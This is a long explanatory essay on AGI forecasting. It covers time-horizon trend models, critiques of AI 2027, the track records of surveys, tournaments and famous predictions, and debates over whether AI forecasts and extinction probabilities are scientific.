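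In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to check the model. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, so they kept only the simulated futures that matched it. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, their milestone for automating research as a whole, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasters came to think 2027 was likely if nobody deliberately slowed down.

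Discarding the simulations that don't match reality is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically right. But when a model gives a low probability to what happens, its structure may be wrong, and the remaining simulations could be wrong too. The forecasters looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. The input is also uncertain, since METR only guessed how much of the acceleration came from AI, and nostalgebraist attributes the acceleration to a late start on reasoning models.

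### Criticism of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes an intelligence explosion month by month. Its forecast of when programming would be automated relied heavily on METR's trend and gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before.

That June, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique aimed mainly at this assumption. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then wherever it starts. A system with a 12-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working year in about 22 months. A system that could only do one-second tasks would get there in about 36, even though its starting horizon is more than 40,000 times shorter.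 The forecast therefore depends little on data about what AI can do today, and titotal thought the forecasters had offered too little reason to expect a curve of that shape.

Lifland replied that some of the criticisms were right and revised the model, but he defended the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. If an AI can eventually do everything people can, however long it takes, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, and steady doubling would never get it there. That is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually, though it doesn't show that the bend has started or how sharp it will be. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026 that people still strongly disagree about this, and that the choice of curve can produce vastly different predictions. That choice matters much less in their method based on coding uplift, which is one reason they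 prefer that method.

Other critics have compared the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* with data. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the curve showed 4 hours by the end of 2025, which would have required more than three doublings in under five months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how well AI does their staff's real work. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and estimated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times what OpenAI's data suggested, which puts the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes, the horizon would reach a working year in 53 months if it doubled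 every 4 months, or in 93 months if it doubled every 7. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Part of that gap probably comes from the conversion. Extending Opus 4.6's 70 minutes at one doubling every 4 months gives about 4 hours by September, which is 20 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time and so have no 80% horizon. A 50% horizon is less sensitive to this. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, still much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated months earlier for Opus 4.6. METR had warned that AI does worse on messier work, and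 Naam's comparison gives an idea of how much worse.

### A trend that broke

Forecasts that extrapolate a trend depend on the trend continuing, and one of the steadiest trends in AI broke in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. In nine months it fell by as much as it would have in more than five years on the old trend.

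Scaling laws had suggested that the line would gradually flatten, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

AI speeding up research could explain the break, but so could ordinary human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of research all at once, using far more computing power than its previous models had needed. Brockman described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

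The data support part of this account. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the old trend was unusually flat and a catch-up would look dramatic. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

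A break in the loss doesn't translate directly into an earlier date for AGI. GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its own successes.

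The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indexes that combine the results of many tests show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Forecasters would have had to revise predictions based on the loss, but not those based on the indexes.

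## How accurate have the predictions been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035, and even in 2035 people may disagree about whether it has arrived. But forecasters have predicted many smaller events with a deadline and a clear test, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Enough of those deadlines have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

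Most of the predictions were probabilities, so a single result rarely proves them right or wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance has not made a mistake if it happens. But if they give a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about 10 should happen. If 25 happened, the forecaster would have badly underestimated their likelihood. A forecaster is well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen.

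A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Scoring systems therefore also give better scores to forecasters who assign high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

### The early promises

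In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

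These predictions show that eminent insiders can be wrong by decades, but people quote them because they failed so badly, so they are a poor guide to predictions in general. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to get a fairer sample. They took a collection of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and calculated how many years ahead each date was. Over a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away. This is suspicious because a date based on evidence should get closer as time passes. Someone who in 1970 expected human-level AI in 20 years should have expected it in about 10 by 1980, unless they had learned something new.

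Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but their data didn't record who was an expert. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, noticed the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about how each person had arrived at the prediction. When Grace's group sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on AGI gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group was more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future.

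The 15-to-25-year pattern is also weaker than it sounds, because almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that window. People who expect AI in 20 years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 200. And many forecasts, including those on Metaculus, have since moved much closer to the present.

### The researcher surveys

Grace's surveys allow a better test because she asked hundreds of researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers as of 2023.

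The predictions that 352 researchers made in 2016 looked very accurate. They expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and got both years exactly right. Overall, they were too early about as often as they were too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% confidence interval.

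The 2022 predictions were much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the researchers expected. That all nine were early proves little, since the earliest date predicted in 2022 was 2024 and no milestone could be late yet. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If they had been well calibrated, we would expect that for at most about three of the 32. Some of the eight had even happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

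Alexander suspects that many researchers give a standard number of years instead of estimating a date, so a fairly hard problem is always five to ten years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had repeated the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the researchers of 2016 were partly lucky, because their usual answer happened to match when language models took off.

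Their longer-range forecasts support this suspicion. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they moved that date to 2037. OpenAI's models did it in October 2026 at the latest, when they proved the local smoothing conjecture. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's systems solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 years earlier.

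The researchers sometimes overestimated progress. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but none could do so by 2023. They were also poor at predicting the order of milestones. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

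Few of those researchers had any training in forecasting. In 2022, a nonprofit called the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on questions that resolve within a year or so. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, the group spent four months on questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and other threats. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

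By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
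| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For the Olympiad gold medal, the experts' typical prediction was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

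If the four results were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

The experts may also have done better on AI more because they were optimistic about technology than because they knew more. Both groups expected too much progress on clean energy, and the experts did worse on those questions. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

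Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. The institute points out that this was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The result still suggests that forecasters need a good reason to depart from a trend.

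The tournament's longer-term forecasts can't be checked yet. Hadshar reports median dates of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts for an AI that could pass a hard Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and learn an old Atari game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts on AI gave 9%. Only five of those experts answered, so the 9% is weak evidence of what AI experts in general thought.

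### The institute's expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions about AI every month or so. So far they have made the same kind of mistake as the forecasters of 2022.

Todd, who is on the panel, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On a set of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed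 $100 billion in July. In an early wave of questions, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help to, by 2040. This happened within about a year, which is consistent with the forecast but much sooner than its 2040 deadline.

The newest results, from April and May 2026, show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

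The experts' error seems to have come from following METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is what the experts predicted. But the horizon had been growing faster for about two years, and doubling every four months would bring it to about 6.4 hours. Todd, who predicted 6 hours, says his own early forecasts were too low because he often chose a value between the two trends.

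The panel's views have also changed. The institute asked its members to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters used to be more sceptical than the experts about how soon AI would advance, but they now expect it to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030.

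The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform 90% of professionals at almost all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Accounting for the other 20% would move the year by which the experts see a 50% chance of AGI to the late 2050s.

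One widely repeated result from the panel is wrong. Gizmodo reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid progress" by 2030, roughly the progress AI companies promise, and the institute's own report had described the figure the same way. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was sure that rapid progress would not happen, but expected 23% of the panel to say it had, would also have answered 23%.

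### Which way the errors ran

The forecasters discussed so far mostly expected slow progress, but another group expected fast progress. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

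| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
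| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group was quite accurate about tests, and its errors were in both directions. Its revenue forecast was off by almost half, even though its members were among the people most excited about AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

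Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and how much people will pay for it, but they have not generally underestimated its effects on society. Todd notes that he and most of the panel expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI diffuses slowly.

In the 2025 results, the members of the group of 421 who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting the tests than those who expected them later. Someone can expect AI to do very well on every test and still think a machine that can do every job is decades away.

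### Famous misses

The best-known prediction that proved too optimistic about AI is probably Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology and were struggling to fill vacancies. Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images and got the timing wrong. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

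Dario Amodei made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn he was saying it had come true inside Anthropic, a much narrower claim.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both predictions as missed, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. But five is a very small sample, and the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. The site also grades a prediction that came true three months late the same as one that never did. Todd thinks AI company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He says people would have done well to assume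 that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had just given ChatGPT a D on one of his exams, bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of them by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 2023 guess by Jessica Taylor that even if language models solved a particular word puzzle by 2025, which they could not do at the time, they would probably still fail a similar one that people found easy. Taylor later marked this as false. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy" about 14 months before the Navier–Stokes result.

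Forecasting is another example. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its test. de Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's, although matching skilled forecasters falls slightly short of matching the best.

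Counting misses on each side would be unfair to the sceptics, because a prediction that something won't happen by 2029 can fail as early as 2023, but the opposite prediction can't fail until 2029. Some of the boldest optimistic predictions are therefore still open, such as Amodei's in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

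The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow every change. The table gives the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The figures come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except those for April 2026, which apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that month.

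| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

When the forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, several newspapers reported that they had postponed a disaster they had predicted for 2027. These reports made the change look bigger than it was, because they compared the year the forecasters had thought most likely for AGI, 2027, with a new date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving. These two dates can differ within a single forecast. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass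 50% until 2029.

The forecasters moved their dates later because progress was slower than in their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, 10 months of progress in the scenario takes about 15 months in reality. For instance, they had predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

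In April 2026 they moved the dates earlier again, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected over the previous few months. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the actual pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Some of its predictions had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario, and the results of a survey on how much the public cares about AI had barely changed.

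The biggest change came in November, when METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic led all the forecasters to move their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They calculated that the acceleration due to AI was about five months ahead of the scenario, and Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. In their boldest August forecast, the chance of that acceleration had been less than 4%.

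If 25 independent events each have a 4% chance of happening, on average one will happen, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance that five or more will happen is only about 0.3%, so a forecaster who gave 25 such events a 4% chance and saw five happen is almost certainly too confident. One surprise is a reason to look for a fault in the model, but it doesn't refute the forecaster.

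Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would have made it already. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's date moved from 2060 to 2031 in five revisions, each to an earlier year. This suggests that Lifland reacted too little to each piece of news, though a run of surprising news could produce the same pattern. Since then, both forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier, which is closer to what a well-calibrated forecaster would do.

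Their newest forecast will soon be easy to check, but it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow AI development and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Most of the predictions scored here covered less than five years. The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s and gathered tens of thousands from 284 experts. He found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In 2015 he wrote that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict such things ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

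Tetlock and colleagues qualified this in 2023, after checking forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock chose these topics because both rarely change, which gave long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Accuracy fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead.

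Some questions about AI in ten years' time are of this easier kind. For example, forecasters can say something useful about how much electricity data centres will use, because power stations take years to build. The date of AGI is much harder to predict, because there are no earlier cases to show how often such a thing happens and small disagreements about the rate of progress compound. If one person expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects every seven, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and more than 7,000 after ten.

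Trusting the long-range views of the best short-range forecasters wouldn't fix this either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

Ten-year forecasts of AGI still have some use, since people making plans have to give the possibility some weight. But the forecasting record rules out confidence in either direction. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 2%, or at 98%, is claiming to forecast ten years ahead more accurately than the superforecasters of 2022 forecast three, when they gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

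## Is AI forecasting science or a grift?

Some critics think that claims about the future of AI are dishonest, not just inaccurate. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, call artificial intelligence "a con". They say that talk about p(doom), the probability of AI wiping out humanity, is "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing the harm AI does today.

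People who call forecasting a grift may mean that forecasters don't believe what they say, that they believe it but profit from it, or that their method isn't science. A critic needs evidence of what forecasters think in private, such as leaked emails, to prove that they are lying. A critic can show that they profit by checking where their income comes from. Anyone can judge the method from a published forecast, without knowing who wrote it.

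Someone can be guilty of one of these charges without being guilty of the others. An astrologer who believes in astrology and works for free is neither lying nor profiting, but still can't predict anyone's future. Bender and Hanna admit that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing, but say what matters is that they can sell it. Although their book is titled *The AI Con*, their charge is mainly about profit.

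### Predicting what nobody knows yet

If Karl Popper was right that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, the method may be hopeless from the start. He set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could do so would already have the knowledge.
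3. So nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second step with an imagined conversation in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody else can invent it later.

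The argument is right that if AGI needs an idea nobody has had, no forecaster can say what the idea is. But people can sometimes predict how fast a field will progress without knowing what anyone will discover, much as a life insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. In 1975 Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number on a chip would soon be doubling about every two years. Starting from 2,300, that gives 2.4 billion by 2011, and Intel released a chip with 2.6 billion that year. Nobody in 1975 could have described all the inventions that made this possible. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple formulas of this kind on the costs of 62 technologies, using only the data available before each date they predicted, and the formulas did fairly well.

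Popper wrote that his argument still allows some predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions.

Regular progress helps forecasters predict only things they can count. Someone in 1975 could have forecast the number of transistors on a chip in 2011, but not that people would carry those chips in their pockets and use them to talk to strangers. To predict the date of AGI, a forecaster has to predict both how much computing power will be available and what a system trained with it will be able to do. Computing power in 2030 can be forecast from past trends, as transistor counts could, but the system's abilities will depend partly on ideas that nobody has had yet.

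### Four tests of a forecast

Philosophers disagree about what separates science from other kinds of inquiry, but some tests don't depend on the answer. Good forecasters state their assumptions, make claims that others can check, and correct their mistakes. Independent researchers should also be able to repeat the work and get a similar result. The table applies these tests to a company head's remark, a survey and a published model.

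| Test | Elon Musk's remark of April 2024 | Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | The AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | One, but too vague to use | The questions are public, but most of the reasoning behind the answers isn't | Yes, with numbers that anyone can change |
| Checkable claims | A date, but no test | Yes, though the main ones may take decades | Yes, some within a year or two |
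| Correction after error | Nothing requires it | New surveys show how the answers change | Published grades and revisions |
| Independent replication | Impossible | Possible, since anyone can ask the same questions | Outsiders have checked parts of it |

Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes in a 2025 essay on the "mythology" of AGI that he also claimed AI's capability was growing by "a factor of 10 every year". Nobody can check that, because capability has no agreed unit. Demis Hassabis made a better forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would match people at any task in five to ten years, because anyone can check it in 2035 by looking for a task that AI can't do.

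It makes sense to treat such remarks as testimony. The speaker may know about models that the public hasn't seen, but listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement and honesty, so the speaker's interests matter a great deal.

The survey comes closer to science. Apart from the effects of wording described earlier, its main weakness is that only about 15% of invited researchers took part. People who think AI will change the world may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by saying little about the subject in the invitation and paying people to reply, but they can't know what the other 85% think.

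The AI Futures Model does best on these tests, which may surprise readers who know it only through *AI 2027*. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus calls that scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and says its storytelling persuades readers more than its forecasting does. Bender and Hanna also described it as science fiction on their podcast. All three are right about the story, because no model can calculate what a president will say in a meeting two years from now. But the forecasters also published numerical predictions with dates and later graded them. Marcus calls AI safety a noble cause and says it would be great if the scenario got the American government to act, but he fears that stoking alarm will do more harm than good.

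In an MIT Technology Review essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory and calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The comparison fits people who promise AGI without a date or a definition, since nothing could prove them wrong, but not forecasters who name a test and a year. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores since the essay also suggests that the dream has some connection with reality.

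### An immature field

In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to early attempts at climate projection. Most of the influential models were each built by a single person or team. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for errors in the code, or test the models under different assumptions. Some inputs are so uncertain that people who start with different beliefs about them may not change their minds when they see the output.

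The review also rates how robust different kinds of evidence are. It gives the highest rating to trends in computing power, the amount of investment and the general move towards earlier dates, and a middle rating to scaling laws. It gives the lowest rating to specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its effect on the economy, which include the numbers newspapers quote most often.

Sarma and colleagues think forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their example is FrontierMath, a test that appears in several of the forecasts scored earlier. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Epoch AI, which built the test, admitted that it should have been more open, but said OpenAI had agreed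 not to train models on the problems.

Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking. Critics accused the company of manipulation because this version differed from the one people could download. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions.

Even RAND has difficulty being independent of AI companies. The review says that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the drafts.

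Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of AGI can also change what they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that the chip industry came to treat Moore's law as a shared plan. Moore said that such a prediction becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it doesn't keep pace. So the regularity that makes Moore's law such a good answer to Popper came partly from engineers trying to meet the prediction.

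Some of the evidence for AI forecasts is circular. Sarma and colleagues trust investment as a signal partly because investors have their own money at stake. But the AI Now Institute says the promise of AGI is central to how companies attract that money. If forecasts persuade people to invest, the investment is not independent evidence for the forecasts, although it may help them come true by paying for more chips.

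A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. If governments slow AI down because someone predicted a disaster in 2027, and none happens that year, the forecaster will look foolish even if the warning worked. People still argue about whether the millennium bug was a false alarm or whether programmers fixed it in time.

### The probability of extinction

It is harder to defend a probability that AI will cause human extinction than a date for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster could justify such a number in only three ways, and that none of them works:

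- **Past cases.** A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers. Nothing like extinction caused by AI has happened before, and neither the extinction of animals nor the Industrial Revolution shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
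- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster is guessing, and the guesses differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor say a good record on other questions can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who differs only in never going below 1%. To tell them apart confidently, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts (27,000 years' worth at ten a day) with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

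This makes the problem look harder than it is, because the imaginary questions cover every level of probability equally. A judge could ask only about very unlikely events. Suppose the second forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. If 1% were right, about five would happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 1%. There will probably be none, and the mistake will be obvious. But someone who is good at estimating the chance of a plane crash may be bad at estimating the chance of extinction, so the objection about past cases still applies.

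Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

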